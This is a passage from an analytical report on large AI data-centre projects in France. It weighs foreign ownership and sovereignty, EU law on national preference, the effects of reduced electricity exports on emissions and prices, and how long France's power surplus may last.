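| Fouju | 1.4 GW | Part of the Emirati €30–50 billion | MGX, Bpifrance, Mistral, Nvidia | Probably Mistral and other AI developers | Planning, early 2026 |
| Data4, Escaudain | 0.7 GW | €5 billion | Brookfield | Companies that rent space for their equipment | Launch confirmed, June 2026 |
| Fluidstack | 1 GW | €10 billion | Fluidstack | AI developers | Memorandum, February 2025 |

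Two smaller projects are further advanced. Nebius, a Dutch cloud company, plans to open a data centre at Béthune, near Lille, at the end of 2026. It will be among the most powerful in Europe and cost €8 billion in total, according to *Nebius lève encore 250 millions d'euros pour son data center* (Mestayer, 2026), published in October after the company raised another €250 million for the project.

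Mistral has its own site at Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris. The company raised $830 million in March 2026 for 13,800 Nvidia chips there, according to W.Media's *SoftBank to invest €75 billion in AI Data Center buildouts across France* (2026). At 2 kW per chip, including each chip's share of the server, they would need about 28 MW before cooling, around a hundredth of the power of SoftBank's first phase.

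### From pledges to running machines

The totals politicians quote mix projects at very different stages. In February 2025 Macron announced €109 billion for AI. *France attracted over EUR110 billion in AI and data center pledges* (Chang, 2026) reports that the Choose France summit of June 2026 brought more than €110 billion in AI and data centre commitments, for about 10 GW of capacity. Macron gave a lower figure for the summit, €93 billion across 71 investments, even though his list also included steel, health, semiconductors and electric tractors.

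The gap arises mainly because Chang counts SoftBank's full €75 billion, while Macron counts only the €45 billion. On Macron's basis, the AI and data centre commitments would come to a little over €80 billion, and the rest of his total could cover the other industries. Adding the February and June totals would count some investment twice, because some of the later projects fulfil earlier pledges. Data4's campus at Escaudain is probably one of them.

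Investors can easily make and abandon pledges. Signed contracts are harder to leave, and SoftBank has signed its partnership with Schneider and formed its joint venture at Bosquel. But officials and investors warned after the summit that grid limits and slow approvals could still delay delivery. Construction is stronger evidence that a project will go ahead, and the best example is Nebius's site at Béthune.

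Existing data centres draw little power by comparison. French data centres drew about 0.5 GW on average in 2024, according to official SDES figures. The eight connected directly to the high-voltage grid in early 2025 had drawn at most 120 MW, according to RTE (2025).

The industry's forecast is also well below the pledges. France Datacenter's *Plaidoyer pour un numérique utile, responsable et ancré dans les territoires* (2026), a lobbying document addressed to local politicians, gives installed capacity as 714 MW in 2024 and forecasts about 2.3 GW by 2030. Only 35 to 40% of that, less than 1 GW, would be for AI. SoftBank alone plans more than three times as much by around the same date. The trade body has no reason to understate its members' growth, so either SoftBank's plan will push capacity far above the forecast or much of the plan will be completed late.

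SoftBank's €45 billion looks too small to fill its buildings with chips. Mistral's purchase works out at about $60,000 per chip. If a sixth of the first phase's 3.1 GW goes to cooling and other overheads, and each chip needs 2 kW, the buildings would hold about 1.3 million chips. At Mistral's price, those would cost about $78 billion (€67 billion). Prices may fall, and SoftBank would get a discount for buying in bulk. Even so, the €45 billion probably pays mostly for buildings, power and cooling, and someone else may own many of the chips.

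### How the 9% depends on joint ventures

French companies' projects account for only 9% of the data centre capacity reserved on the grid, according to Breizh-Info's November 2026 report on the Shift Project's analysis. The 9% is a share of connection rights, which totalled nearly 21 GW in October, not of data centres in service. That is about 1.9 GW of French projects, many of which may never be built.

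Any such count depends on what makes a project French, and joint ventures are hard to classify. Fouju's 1.4 GW would be nearly 7% of the reserved capacity. If the 9% French share includes Fouju, all other French companies together hold only about 0.5 GW. If it doesn't, counting Fouju as French would raise the share to almost 16%. Bosquel is also hard to classify because Sesterce is French but holds only a minority stake, as is Data4, which operates in France but has an owner in Canada.

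The count would also put any Dutch or German project in the same foreign category as an American one, although someone worried about European independence would treat them differently. Still, it would take several large reclassifications to raise the French share from 9% to a majority, so it's safe to conclude that foreign groups control most of the reserved capacity.

*Data centers en France* (Kloetzli, 2026) cites a European Commission report forecasting that Amazon, Microsoft and Google will operate 65% of Europe's data centres by 2028. The French figure instead covers the companies planning data centres there, which may rent them out to others.

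### Should French electricity go to European firms first?

Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, argued for a European preference at a lunch on AI during the G7 summit on 17 June 2026. His audience included Macron, Ursula von der Leyen and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. "Electricity is the primary substrate," he said, adding that Europe had to control the infrastructure. In July, Stan (2026) reported in *France's energy advantage is its AI edge, if it keeps it* that the speech had started a debate over whether France should reserve its cheap power for European AI companies or let American ones use it too.

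Mensch has a good point about scarcity. European AI companies can buy the same chips as their American rivals but have much less money, so cheap, plentiful electricity is one of the few advantages they could have at home. If richer companies take the best grid connections first, they will get that advantage instead. France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence (2025), has noted that some large companies, notably American ones, are already securing partnerships for low-carbon electricity.

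Mensch also has a commercial interest, since Mistral would face less competition for power. But Mistral itself buys American chips and is building at Fouju with an Emirati investor. A rule that reserved power for wholly European projects could exclude the largest project Mistral is part of.

European firms can also use far less than the capacity on offer. Mistral's 13,800 chips would draw about a third of one per cent of what Macron's 90 TWh could supply. Reserving electricity for European firms therefore makes little sense at present. Reserving a few connection sites makes more sense, because sites with strong grid connections are scarce and a foreign owner could occupy one for decades. France could continue to export the unused electricity, but it would lose the investment while the sites stayed empty.

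The government argues that foreign money will give Europe computing capacity sooner than European companies could build it. Macron wants France to become by far Europe's leading host of data centres. Roland Lescure, the economy minister, said in SoftBank's announcement that the project creates jobs and "contributes to our goal of digital sovereignty". DGE's *Implantation de centres de données* (2025), a guide from the economy ministry's enterprise department, gives the sovereignty of the French digital sector as a reason to host data centres. In a 2026 report, a committee of the Sénat, the upper house of parliament, called France Europe's third-largest data centre market and urged the country to make more of its potential to attract investors.

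The government's argument is strong on speed and money but weaker on sovereignty, because SoftBank has not promised to reserve any of its computing capacity for French or European users.

### Jobs, tax and access to computing

Data centres supported 48,400 jobs in France in 2024, of which 30,000 were direct, according to EY's *Etude d’impact économique, social et environnemental de la filière des datacenters* (2025). The total had grown by 6.5% a year since 2018. France Datacenter says 91% of the jobs are permanent.

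Multiplying these figures by the growth in capacity would be wrong. EY's direct jobs include people who design, build and equip data centres, and many of those jobs depend on continued construction. EY's total works out at 12 to 42 direct jobs per megawatt, depending on whether one uses ADEME's estimate of French capacity or the trade body's. SoftBank and Sesterce expect 400 permanent jobs at Bosquel, or 0.4 per megawatt. A site that large needs far fewer people per megawatt than older, smaller data centres.

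The investment per job is correspondingly high. Macron expected the €93 billion announced at the 2026 summit to create more than 15,000 jobs, or about €6 million per job. He said recent summits had delivered €87 billion of investment and over 50,000 jobs, or about €1.7 million per job. At SoftBank's average cost per gigawatt, each permanent job at Bosquel would require about €36 million. The factories at Dunkirk could employ more people than the data centres, and SoftBank speaks of thousands of skilled jobs across the whole programme, including engineering and manufacturing.

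According to a Sénat summary, data centres pay the same taxes as other businesses, including corporation tax, value added tax, local taxes on property and business activity, and electricity tax. Corporation tax is the hardest to predict because a foreign group can lower its taxable profit in France by having its French company pay interest or fees to other parts of the group, although tax rules limit this.

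A 1 GW campus running all year would pay about €88 million in electricity tax at the reduced rate of €10 per MWh, or about €26 million at the €3 rate the industry wants. But if the campus also qualified for the largest grid discount, other grid users would have to cover €131 million to €175 million a year, more than the state would collect from the tax at either rate.

Local people gain mainly from property and business taxes. At Bosquel, the joint venture also plans a community centre and a €10 million fund, managed with the region, to promote AI in local businesses, schools and associations. The fund is less than a thousandth of SoftBank's average cost per gigawatt. A Senate bill on data centres originally proposed to raise more money from them, partly through a charge on cooling water. In its summary, the Sénat criticises the proposal for assuming, before anyone had measured it, that the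 industry pays too little.

Access to computing could be worth more than jobs or tax revenue, but hosting a data centre doesn't guarantee that access. SoftBank and Sesterce say that Bosquel is close enough to Paris, Brussels, Amsterdam, London and Frankfurt to serve customers there quickly. A French laboratory would have to compete with those customers on price. It would benefit indirectly if the extra capacity made computing cheaper across Europe.

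The Shift Project estimates that data centres abroad consume 60% of the electricity used for France's digital activity. The Groupe de travail numérique cites an ADEME forecast that this share could reach two thirds if present trends continue. New data centres in France would reduce the share only if they served French users, so a campus that trains models for American companies would not change it.

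### What foreign ownership puts at risk

Several companies can share control of one data centre. One may own the land and building, another the chips, while a third runs the software and a fourth supplies the AI model. For example, SoftBank might own a hall at Dunkirk where an American company runs its own machines. This is plausible because SoftBank is a major shareholder in OpenAI. Under that arrangement, the American company's nationality would matter more than SoftBank's.

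Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can order companies subject to American jurisdiction to hand over data they control, even if the data are stored in France. European data protection law may forbid the transfer, in which case the company cannot comply with both laws. A Japanese landlord that never handles its tenants' data poses little risk of this kind.

An operator could also withdraw a service, raise its price or give its own affiliates priority when chips are scarce. France has some protection because the building and the grid connection cannot be moved to another country. But the state would struggle to run the specialised chips without the operator's software and staff, so owning the site would be of limited use in a dispute.

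EGE's *Souveraineté numérique* (2026), a report from a Paris school of economic warfare, concludes that a data centre on French soil does not guarantee sovereignty if the operator, capital and technology are foreign. Hiver (2026), in *«On ne sera jamais 100% indépendants»*, adds that the materials come from all over the world. French ownership would not solve that problem, since Mistral's data centre depends on Nvidia for new chips, as SoftBank's will.

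Relying on one investor for so much capacity is also a financial risk, whatever the investor's nationality. If SoftBank ran short of money halfway through, France could be left with unfinished buildings and gigawatts of unused grid capacity. A French company could fail too, and would probably find it harder to raise €45 billion.

### Would EU law allow a preference?

France could not simply tell EDF or RTE to serve European companies first. EU treaties forbid discrimination by nationality and protect companies' freedom to set up in any member state. A company formed under a member state's law, with its registered office in the EU, has that freedom even if its shareholders are American or Japanese, so SoftBank or Amazon can obtain it through a European subsidiary. The EU's electricity directive also requires grid operators to treat users without discrimination, so RTE could not move a project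 back in the queue because of its owner.

Member states can restrict these freedoms to protect public security, but the EU's Court of Justice interprets the exception narrowly. In *Xella Magyarország* (2023), it ruled against Hungary for blocking a foreign-owned EU company from buying a gravel quarry. Hungary had argued that it needed to secure local supplies of building materials, but the court said a government must show a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society. In *Campus Oil* (1984), it had accepted that Ireland's petroleum supply was such an interest. France would have to show that its supply of AI computing is one too. It might succeed for computing used by the armed forces or hospitals, but would find it much harder for a commercial chatbot.

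France can also screen some foreign investments on security grounds and attach conditions to them. But this power applies mainly to purchases of existing French companies, and SoftBank is building new sites.

A preference based on what a data centre does would be easier to defend than one based on who owns it. When the state or a port offers land, it could favour projects that set aside computing for universities and small companies or protect data from foreign legal orders, and SoftBank could compete on those terms too.

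EGE wants French law to distinguish sovereign data centres from those that merely bring in investment. A sovereign data centre would need a French or European operator, a strategic purpose, and data protected by European privacy law and SecNumCloud, a French security certificate for cloud services. SecNumCloud limits non-European shareholders in the provider to 24% individually and 39% together. The state can already ask for the certificate when it buys services for sensitive data. If it bought enough of these services, European operators would have customers for new data centres, and France would not need to refuse anyone else a grid connection.

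## What happens to Europe's emissions and prices if France exports less?

When a data centre in France uses electricity that France would otherwise have exported, power stations abroad often have to produce more, and some of them burn gas or coal. If efficient gas plants replaced all the lost exports, a site drawing a constant 1 GW would add about 3 million tonnes of CO₂ a year to Europe's emissions. Using the average emissions of French electricity instead gives less than 0.2 million tonnes. The real figure is probably between the two, because sometimes the power lines to France's neighbours are full or low-carbon plants have spare output.

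### Who uses the exports now

Italy uses more French electricity than any other foreign country. In 2025, France sent Italy 26.2 TWh more across their shared border than it received. It also sent Switzerland 20.1 TWh more than it received, but the Swiss grid passes on about 80% of what arrives from France. Including electricity that reaches Italy through other countries, RTE estimates that Italy receives 36% of French exports, or 33 TWh, while Switzerland itself uses 4 TWh.

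RTE uses flow tracing to estimate where France's exported electricity goes. If Switzerland imports from France while exporting to Italy, RTE treats part of the French electricity as going to Italy. The results come from a model, not from meters, and they don't show which country would receive less if France exported less.

About 23 TWh of French electricity went to Britain. Germany and Belgium together used about 18 TWh, excluding the 30% of their French imports that flowed on to other European countries. Portugal, which has no border with France, used 3 TWh, and Spain used 2 TWh. Austria, Poland, Denmark, the Netherlands and other countries shared about 10 TWh.

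Several of these countries now rely on imports. Imports have met 17 to 19% of Italian consumption since a new line from France opened in 2023. Germany closed its last reactors that year, and Belgium shut five of its seven between 2022 and 2025.

### Average and marginal emissions

The average emissions of an electricity system are its total emissions divided by its total output. Marginal emissions are the extra emissions caused by using one more kilowatt-hour. The average is useful for sharing out a country's emissions among its users, but the marginal figure shows how emissions change when a new data centre starts up. Global Chance, a French association of energy experts, makes the same distinction and complains that political arguments over electric heating influenced which method France used.

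The choice still matters commercially. EDF (2026) tells its staff not to use marginal reasoning when counting the CO₂ that its projects avoid. Yet in the same document, EDF accepts that a new EDF wind farm in France changes the emissions of other companies' plants, which is the kind of effect a marginal calculation is meant to measure.

French electricity generation emitted an average of 19.6 g of CO₂ per kilowatt-hour in 2025, according to RTE. At that rate, a data centre drawing 1 GW all year would use 8.76 TWh and account for about 172,000 tonnes of CO₂.

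If the most efficient gas plants abroad replaced every kilowatt-hour of lost exports, the site would cause about 3 million tonnes of CO₂ emissions a year, 17 times the first figure. RTE assumes that burning gas emits 0.204 tonnes of CO₂ per megawatt-hour of fuel and that these plants turn 60% of the fuel's energy into electricity, so each megawatt-hour of electricity emits 0.34 tonnes. If the least efficient gas plants replaced the exports, the site would cause about 5 million tonnes a year.

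| Assumption | Grams of CO₂ per kWh | Million tonnes a year for 1 GW |
|---|---|---|
| French average | 19.6 | 0.17 |
| European average | 175 | 1.5 |
| Average saving from French exports, as RTE estimates it | about 290 | 2.6 |
| Efficient gas plants replace everything | 340 | 3.0 |
| Inefficient gas plants replace everything | 583 | 5.1 |

These figures cover only emissions from the power stations. Including fuel extraction, fuel transport and plant construction would raise the French average to 29 g and the figure for efficient gas plants to 389 g.

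The third row comes from RTE's estimate that French exports prevented almost 27 million tonnes of emissions in 2025, nearly half of them in Italy and a fifth in Germany. For each hour, RTE compares the average emissions of French electricity with those of the importing country's electricity. This is simple to calculate, but it assumes that without French electricity the importing country would have increased output from all its plants by the same proportion. Solar panels and wind turbines could have produced more only if operators had been curtailing their output. RTE acknowledges that the method doesn't account for how a change in trade would affect which plants run.

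### When extra demand displaces little gas

The estimate that assumes gas replaces all the lost exports is too high for hours when France has low-carbon electricity that nobody is buying. In those hours, a data centre uses electricity that reactors or solar farms would otherwise not have generated, so exports do not fall.

When France has too much electricity, its neighbours often do too. French prices were negative in 513 hours in 2025, and in 483 of those hours at least one neighbouring country also had negative prices. If France had exported less in those 483 hours, its neighbours could often have filled the gap by letting their own wind and solar farms produce more.

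Another gigawatt of demand in France does not reduce exports to Italy when the lines between the two countries are full and the Italian price is well above the French one, so Italian gas plants produce no more than before. In 2025, prices averaged €61 per megawatt-hour in France and €116 in Italy, a gap that shows the lines were often full.

Even when the line to Italy is full, other lines may have room. The extra demand may then reduce exports to Germany or Belgium, where gas or coal plants could make up the difference. Comparing the French price with each neighbour's is a better test, since similar prices usually mean that the line between two countries still has room.

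For *The role of the French nuclear fleet within European integrated power markets* (2026), a study commissioned by the French nuclear energy society (SFEN), the consultancy Aurora Energy Research simulated every hour of 2026. In the simulation, the French price was within €5 of at least one of five neighbours' prices in close to 70% of hours. It was that close to each individual neighbour's price in only 17 to 27% of hours.

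In most hours, extra French demand could change how much power stations generate in at least one other country. That country would often not be Italy, even though Italy uses the most French electricity. France would usually cut exports to Italy last, because prices are highest there.

In the remaining 30% or so of hours, French plants would probably have to supply most of the extra demand. Sometimes a reactor could do this with almost no extra emissions, but on a winter evening it might take a gas plant. A hydroelectric dam can also meet the demand, but this leaves it with less water for later. If a gas plant has to run then to make up the difference, the emissions are only delayed.

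For example, the site would cause about 1.5 million tonnes of emissions a year if gas plants replaced half of the electricity it uses, and about 2.2 million if they replaced three quarters. Both figures are several times what the French average would give, but well below the result if gas replaced all of it. Coal could push the total higher, since a coal plant emits more than twice as much as an efficient gas plant over its life cycle.

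The effect on emissions depends heavily on the time of day. France was a net importer from Germany and Belgium between noon and 2 pm on almost 40% of days in 2025, mainly because of those countries' solar power. Between 5 pm and 8 am, it was a net importer only about 7% of the time. A data centre that moved work from the evening to midday would therefore tend to cause fewer emissions, even if it used the same amount of electricity overall.

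These figures will also change as neighbouring countries build more solar power. pv magazine's *From night to noon* argues that France already exports less to Spain because Spain has cheaper electricity for many hours, and that the same could happen at other borders. Italy still relies heavily on gas, but if it adds enough solar panels, a French kilowatt-hour exported at noon will no longer replace much gas there.

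RTE expects to complete a 700 MW line to Ireland in 2028 and a line to Spain by 2030. These lines would let France export more, so more of the electricity that a French data centre used could have replaced gas abroad. The further interconnections Macron has requested would therefore help Europe use low-carbon electricity, but would also increase the emissions caused by using it in France.

### The same data centre in another country

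Whether a data centre in France is good for the climate depends on what its owner would have done otherwise. It adds emissions if the owner would not have built it at all, but could reduce them if the owner would have built it somewhere that would burn more gas to power it.

A 1 GW site in Germany that ran entirely on extra output from efficient gas plants would cause 3 million tonnes of CO₂ emissions a year, and more if coal plants supplied part of its power. When the power lines between France and Germany have spare capacity, moving the site across the border makes little difference to emissions, because the same power stations respond to the extra demand. A site in France would cause lower emissions when the lines are full and French low-carbon plants have output to spare. In Aurora's simulation, French and German prices were more than €5 apart in most hours, which suggests that the lines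 were often full.

Ireland has no direct line to France yet, so French electricity can reach it only through Britain. The Shift Project's *The data centre sector* says data centres already use more than 20% of the electricity available in Ireland. If gas met all the extra demand there, a new site would again cause 3 to 5 million tonnes of emissions a year, depending on the plants' efficiency.

The same range applies to a site in the United States that runs on gas, which is the main American answer to AI's electricity needs so far, according to The Shift Project. *Powering the Future of AI* (Hemmati, Oluleye and Charitopoulos, 2026) reports that in northern Virginia, the world's largest data centre market, planned gas capacity rose by 20% in 2025 and some utilities kept coal plants open longer. Moving a gas-powered site from the United States to France would cut emissions by about 1.5 million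 tonnes a year if gas abroad replaced half of the electricity the site used in France. Macron's argument for running AI on French electricity is therefore strongest when the alternative is such a site.

Hemmati and colleagues, at University College London and Imperial College London, modelled the growth of data centres in 33 European countries up to 2050. Their model calculates the cheapest combination of new power plants, storage and cross-border lines, and simulates 12 representative days for each period. They compared a scenario with no extra demand from AI with 21 scenarios in which AI adds between 73 and 723 TWh a year by 2050. In 17 of the 21, emissions rose above the planned path at some point between 2030 and 2045, because gas and coal plants ran more.

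In one moderate scenario, Europe has about 53 GW of large data centres by 2050 and emits 77 million tonnes more between 2030 and 2050 than it would without them. The increase varies widely between countries.

| Country | Extra emissions, 2030–2050 | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| France | Under 1 million tonnes | More nuclear power and hydrogen-fuelled turbines |
| Italy | 10 million tonnes | More gas |
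| United Kingdom | About 7 million tonnes | More gas, partly offset by carbon capture |
| Germany | About 5 million tonnes | More gas and some coal |
| Ireland | 1 million tonnes | More gas |

France has 8.5 GW of data centres in this scenario, close to the total of the large projects announced there, while Italy has only 1.6 GW. The result supports building in France, but the model counts emissions in the country where power stations burn the fuel. If a French data centre reduced exports and an Italian gas plant made up the difference, the model would attribute the plant's emissions to Italy.

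The French result also depends on plants that the model adds or runs more over the next 25 years, so it is weak evidence of what would happen if data centres used today's exports. In the model, French reactors produce an extra 120 TWh and hydrogen turbines an extra 18 TWh between 2030 and 2050, an average of about 7 TWh a year. By 2050, 8.5 GW of data centres would use several times that much, even at half power. Other plants or trade would have to supply the rest.

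Hemmati and colleagues' Italian figure looks low for a different reason. Producing 67 TWh in efficient gas plants would emit about 23 million tonnes of CO₂, more than twice the increase they report. The biomass plants with carbon capture that Italy also uses in the model may explain the difference. The study leaves out data centres' ability to shift their work, as well as local grid limits and connection queues, which could change where companies build.

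### What the emissions cap changes

Power stations in the EU must hand over one allowance for each tonne of CO₂ they emit. The EU caps the total number of allowances and lowers the cap over time. The same cap covers heavy industry. If Italian gas plants need 3 million more allowances because France exports less, other companies have 3 million fewer to use. The price of allowances rises, and some of those companies find it cheaper to cut their emissions than to buy allowances.

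If the cap were completely fixed, a data centre would therefore change where and when Europe emits CO₂ but not the total. That would remove most of France's climate advantage over Germany or Ireland, since all three are under the same cap. The advantage over the United States, which has no national cap on power station emissions, would remain.

In practice the EU cap is not completely fixed. When companies hold many unused allowances, the EU moves some into a reserve and can cancel part of that reserve. If gas plants need more allowances, fewer go unused, so the EU may cancel fewer and total emissions can rise. Politicians can also loosen future caps if allowances become too expensive. Britain, which buys almost a quarter of France's electricity exports, left the EU scheme and set up its own.

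Allowances cost an average of €74.40 per tonne of CO2 in 2025. At that price, the gas plants replacing a 1 GW site's electricity would pay about €220 million a year for 3 million tonnes. That would add about €25 to the cost of each megawatt-hour, and electricity buyers would pay much of it. RTE's *Bilan prévisionnel 2025-2035* (2026) assumes that an allowance will cost €120 in 2030 if France meets its climate targets and €80 if it doesn't. Higher allowance prices would encourage cleaner production, but steel and cement makers would face them as well as power companies.

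### How constant demand changes prices

On the day-ahead market, the most expensive plant needed to meet demand sets the price for all the electricity sold in that period. A new data centre adds a little to demand in every hour. The price hardly moves if a reactor with spare capacity can supply the extra electricity, but it can rise sharply if an old gas plant has to run.

New electricity demand would make negative prices less common. More than half of France's negative-price hours in 2025 had prices within ten cents of zero, so a small increase in demand could have prevented many of them. The effect on the annual average price would be small, since even if every negative price had been zero, the 2025 average would have been only about €0.40 per megawatt-hour higher.

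The SFEN study gives a better idea of how several gigawatts of extra demand could affect prices and emissions. Aurora modelled a fall in the average available capacity of French reactors from 44 GW to 37 GW, as in 2022. Losing 7 GW of supply is similar to adding 7 GW of constant demand, although reactor availability varies with the season, unlike a data centre's demand. The average French price rose by more than €15 per megawatt-hour, from €66 in the central case. Prices in neighbouring countries rose by €1 to €6, and emissions rose by 8%.

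That averages about €2 per megawatt-hour in France for each gigawatt, and less than €1 in neighbouring countries. The first gigawatt would probably raise prices by less than this and later ones by more, because each gigawatt uses up the cheapest remaining plants first. Using the same simple average, SoftBank's full 5 GW would raise French prices by about €11 per megawatt-hour if nobody added new supply.

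Aurora used market assumptions from October 2025, before the war with Iran. RTE reported in July 2026 that gas had since cost around €45 to €50 per megawatt-hour. At €45, even an efficient plant spends about €75 on fuel for each megawatt-hour of electricity, or about €100 including carbon allowances. The effect on prices could therefore be larger than the study suggests. SFEN promotes nuclear power, so it has an interest in showing how much reactors are worth, but it is reasonable to expect a large effect from losing 7 GW.

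The effect would be greatest in bad weather. Aurora also simulated a cold spell like that of February 2012 and a period of very little wind and sun. With fewer reactors available, average prices during these events rose by up to 67% compared with the central case, and France became a net importer during the cold spell. Emissions rose by 11% in the cold spell and 8% in the period of little wind and sun.

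A data centre could also avoid much of its effect on other users' bills by pausing some of its work when electricity is expensive. *Identifying demand-side measures that matter most for Europe's decarbonisation* (2025), a modelling study, found that a constant 5% cut in electricity demand has only a small effect on average prices, while cutting demand when electricity reaches €200 per megawatt-hour lowers them more clearly.

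When cross-border power lines have spare capacity, power stations in several countries can respond to a new French data centre, so prices rise only slightly but over a wide area. When the lines are full, France has to meet the extra demand alone. French prices then rise more, but emissions rise less because fewer gas plants abroad start up.

Over the longer term, companies can respond to higher prices by building new plants, but these also cost money. In Hemmati and colleagues' moderate scenario, the extra data centres raise the average cost of producing electricity by 2050 from €106 to €120 per megawatt-hour in Germany and from €125 to €160 in the United Kingdom. These figures include the cost of building the plants and are not forecasts of the market price.

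### Who gains from higher prices

French factories that use a lot of electricity benefit from the current surplus. In December 2025, electricity for delivery throughout 2026 cost €49.75 per megawatt-hour in France, according to Argus Media's *Viewpoint* (2025), which attributed the price slump to weak demand and strong supply. Forward prices in Germany and Belgium were several tens of euros higher. If data centres raised French prices, French factories would lose part of this advantage over their German competitors.

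An increase of €2 per megawatt-hour would cost French users about €0.9 billion a year if it reached every bill. Users with fixed-price contracts would not pay it until those contracts ended. The state's refund would not offset the increase, because it starts only at much higher prices. Most of the money would go to French producers, above all EDF. The state would receive some of it as EDF's owner, but users such as chemical plants would still have higher bills.

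Producers have reason to welcome new demand. Wholesale prices are now below the long-term cost of producing electricity in France, and RTE notes that this helps industry but puts the finances of many power plants in doubt. Exports already support French prices. In early 2026, Energy Connects' *French Power Glut Sends Spring Prices to Lowest Since 2020* quoted an analyst who expected France's spring prices to depend largely on its ability to export. A data centre would also support prices by giving producers another buyer.

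Higher demand can also lower the whole system's cost per megawatt-hour, because it spreads the fixed cost of existing plants over more electricity. The Syndicat des énergies renouvelables (2025), the renewable energy trade body, cites an RTE finding that this cost would be €7 lower if France moved quickly from fossil fuels to electricity than if it moved slowly. The trade body's members would sell some of that electricity. RTE's scenario covers cars, heating and factories as well as data centres, and a lower system cost doesn't guarantee a lower market price.

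In importing countries, users gain from cheap French electricity while local power stations lose sales. Italian buyers would prefer France to keep exporting, but the owner of an Italian gas plant could earn more if France stopped. Italy is better protected than its 36% share suggests, because its high prices would keep attracting French electricity after exports to cheaper markets fell. Germany and Belgium could lose French supplies sooner, particularly on winter evenings, when solar panels produce nothing.

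## How long will the surplus last as other demand grows?

RTE expects France to have more electricity than it can easily sell until at least 2027 or 2028. After that, the surplus depends on how quickly drivers, households and factories replace oil and gas with electricity. If France met its climate targets and produced no more electricity than in 2025, the extra demand would use up the 2025 surplus by about 2032. If it missed the targets, much of the surplus could remain in 2035.

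### RTE's fast and slow paths

RTE published its ten-year outlook in December 2025. In its summary, RTE writes that overcapacity will last at least a few years and that demand is unlikely to rise much before 2028. The dates of 2027 to 2028 come from *RTE warns of prolonged power overcapacity in France through 2028*, a summary by the energy data company Enerdata.

The outlook has two main paths. On the "fast decarbonisation" path, France meets its climate targets, its industry recovers and its economy grows by 1.1% a year. On the "slow decarbonisation" path, growth is 0.6% a year and France reaches its 2030 emissions target about three years late. RTE calls the fast path desirable but doesn't consider it the most likely. The table gives electricity use on each path in terawatt-hours, using figures from RTE's *La consommation d’électricité* (2025).

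| Use | 2024 | Fast, 2030 | Fast, 2035 | Slow, 2030 | Slow, 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transport | 15 | 32 | 56 | 24 | 38 |
| Industry | 100 | 112 | 123 | 101 | 106 |
| Making hydrogen | 0 | 15 | 42 | 5 | 15 |
| Data centres on dedicated sites | 5 | 15 | 32 | 10 | 21 |
| Homes, offices and shops | 270 | 273 | 263 | 273 | 262 |
| Total, including grid losses and other uses | 447 | 510 | 580 | 470 | 505 |

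On RTE's fast path, demand grows by about 12 TWh a year until 2030, as fast as it did in the 1980s and 1990s. On the slow path, it only returns to its pre-pandemic level in 2030. RTE also tested a case in which demand stays flat until 2030 because companies abandon almost all their projects.

RTE bases its data centre figures on signed connection contracts. On its fast path, it assumes that developers complete about 60% of the capacity due before 2030, compared with 30% on the slow path. On both paths, it expects the new sites to use only 20% of their connection capacity in 2030, because a data centre takes about ten years to fill up.

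Even the slow path requires data centres' electricity use to grow faster than it did in 2024, when it rose by 7% according to SDES. At 7% a year, they would use about 9 TWh in 2035, less than half of RTE's slow-path figure. To reach the fast-path figure, their use would have to grow by about 20% a year.

But RTE made these forecasts before SoftBank announced its French sites. If SoftBank's first 3.1 GW ran at a load factor of 60%, it would use 16 TWh a year, slightly more than RTE expects all dedicated data centres to use in 2030 on the fast path. SoftBank is unlikely to fill its sites that early, but by 2035 its demand could mean that RTE's forecasts are too low.

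### How much would cars, heating and factories absorb?

The government wants to cut fossil fuels' share of French energy use from nearly 60% to between 30% and 35% by 2035, mainly by switching cars, heating and industry to electricity. But electricity's share has not risen since the mid-2000s, according to RTE's *Tableau de bord de l'électrification* (2026).

On the fast path, transport and industry would use about 30 TWh more in 2030 than in 2024, a third of Macron's 90 TWh. By 2035 they would use about 64 TWh more. Electric cars and vans would account for much of this increase. RTE expects about 18 million of them on French roads by 2035, using 35 TWh a year.

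Heating would absorb almost none of the surplus over a full year. Heat pumps would replace many gas and oil boilers, but better insulation and more efficient appliances would save at least as much electricity as the pumps added. The pumps would still raise demand on cold evenings, when the surplus is smallest.

Hydrogen accounts for another 42 TWh by 2035. Factories can make it by splitting water with electricity, then use it for steelmaking, refining, or producing synthetic fuel for ships and aircraft. With hydrogen included and the savings in buildings subtracted, the fast path would absorb roughly 100 TWh by 2035. France could therefore use its entire 2025 surplus to replace fossil fuels, even if it built no new data centres.

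On the slow path, the same uses would absorb only about 36 TWh by 2035, leaving more than half of the surplus. Data centres would add 16 TWh, so they would make up a larger share of demand growth than on the fast path.

### What happens if production grows too?

In PPE3, the government aims for 650 to 693 TWh of low-carbon electricity in 2035, at least a quarter more than the 521 TWh produced in 2025. If France met that target and followed the fast path, it would have 70 to 113 TWh left over, about as much as it has now. On the slow path it would have 145 to 188 TWh left over, probably more than it could sell. RTE expects net exports on that path to level off at 80 to 110 TWh in 2030 for lack of buyers abroad.

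Institut Avant-garde (2026), a French think tank, notes that production has recently outpaced consumption. The potential output of French wind farms, solar farms and dams grew by 9 TWh a year between 2021 and 2025, more than twice as fast as in the previous five years. For 2026 to 2030, RTE counts about 10 GW of solar and 3 GW of onshore wind that already have permits, public support and a right to connect to the grid. These projects would generate about 18 TWh a year at typical French output.

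The next table estimates France's net exports in 2035, starting from the 92 TWh exported in 2025. The last column assumes data centres use 80 TWh, The Shift Project's high forecast, instead of RTE's 32 TWh. A negative number means France would have to import electricity or find other sources.

| Growth in production by 2035 | Slow path | Fast path | Fast path with 80 TWh of data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
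| None | 38 TWh | −37 TWh | −85 TWh |
| Only the wind and solar already secured | 56 TWh | −19 TWh | −67 TWh |
| 9 TWh more each year | 128 TWh | 53 TWh | 5 TWh |

The real figures would be less extreme. Reactors could reduce the deficits by producing some of the electricity they now hold back for lack of buyers. High prices would also discourage some demand, and falling prices would eventually attract more. But the table shows that the amount France builds matters at least as much as the number of data centres it hosts.

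How long the surplus lasts also depends on demand from France's neighbours. They will buy less French electricity if they build wind and solar farms faster than their demand grows, and more if they electrify quickly. RTE estimates that this could raise or lower French net exports by about 50 TWh.

### Forecasts for 2050

In long-term scenarios updated on 2 December 2026, RTE estimates that France will need between 650 and 920 TWh of electricity in 2050 to reach carbon neutrality, with 810 TWh in the central case, according to Enerdata's *RTE raises France's 2050 electricity demand outlook to 810 TWh* (2026). Five years earlier, the central figure was about 650 TWh.

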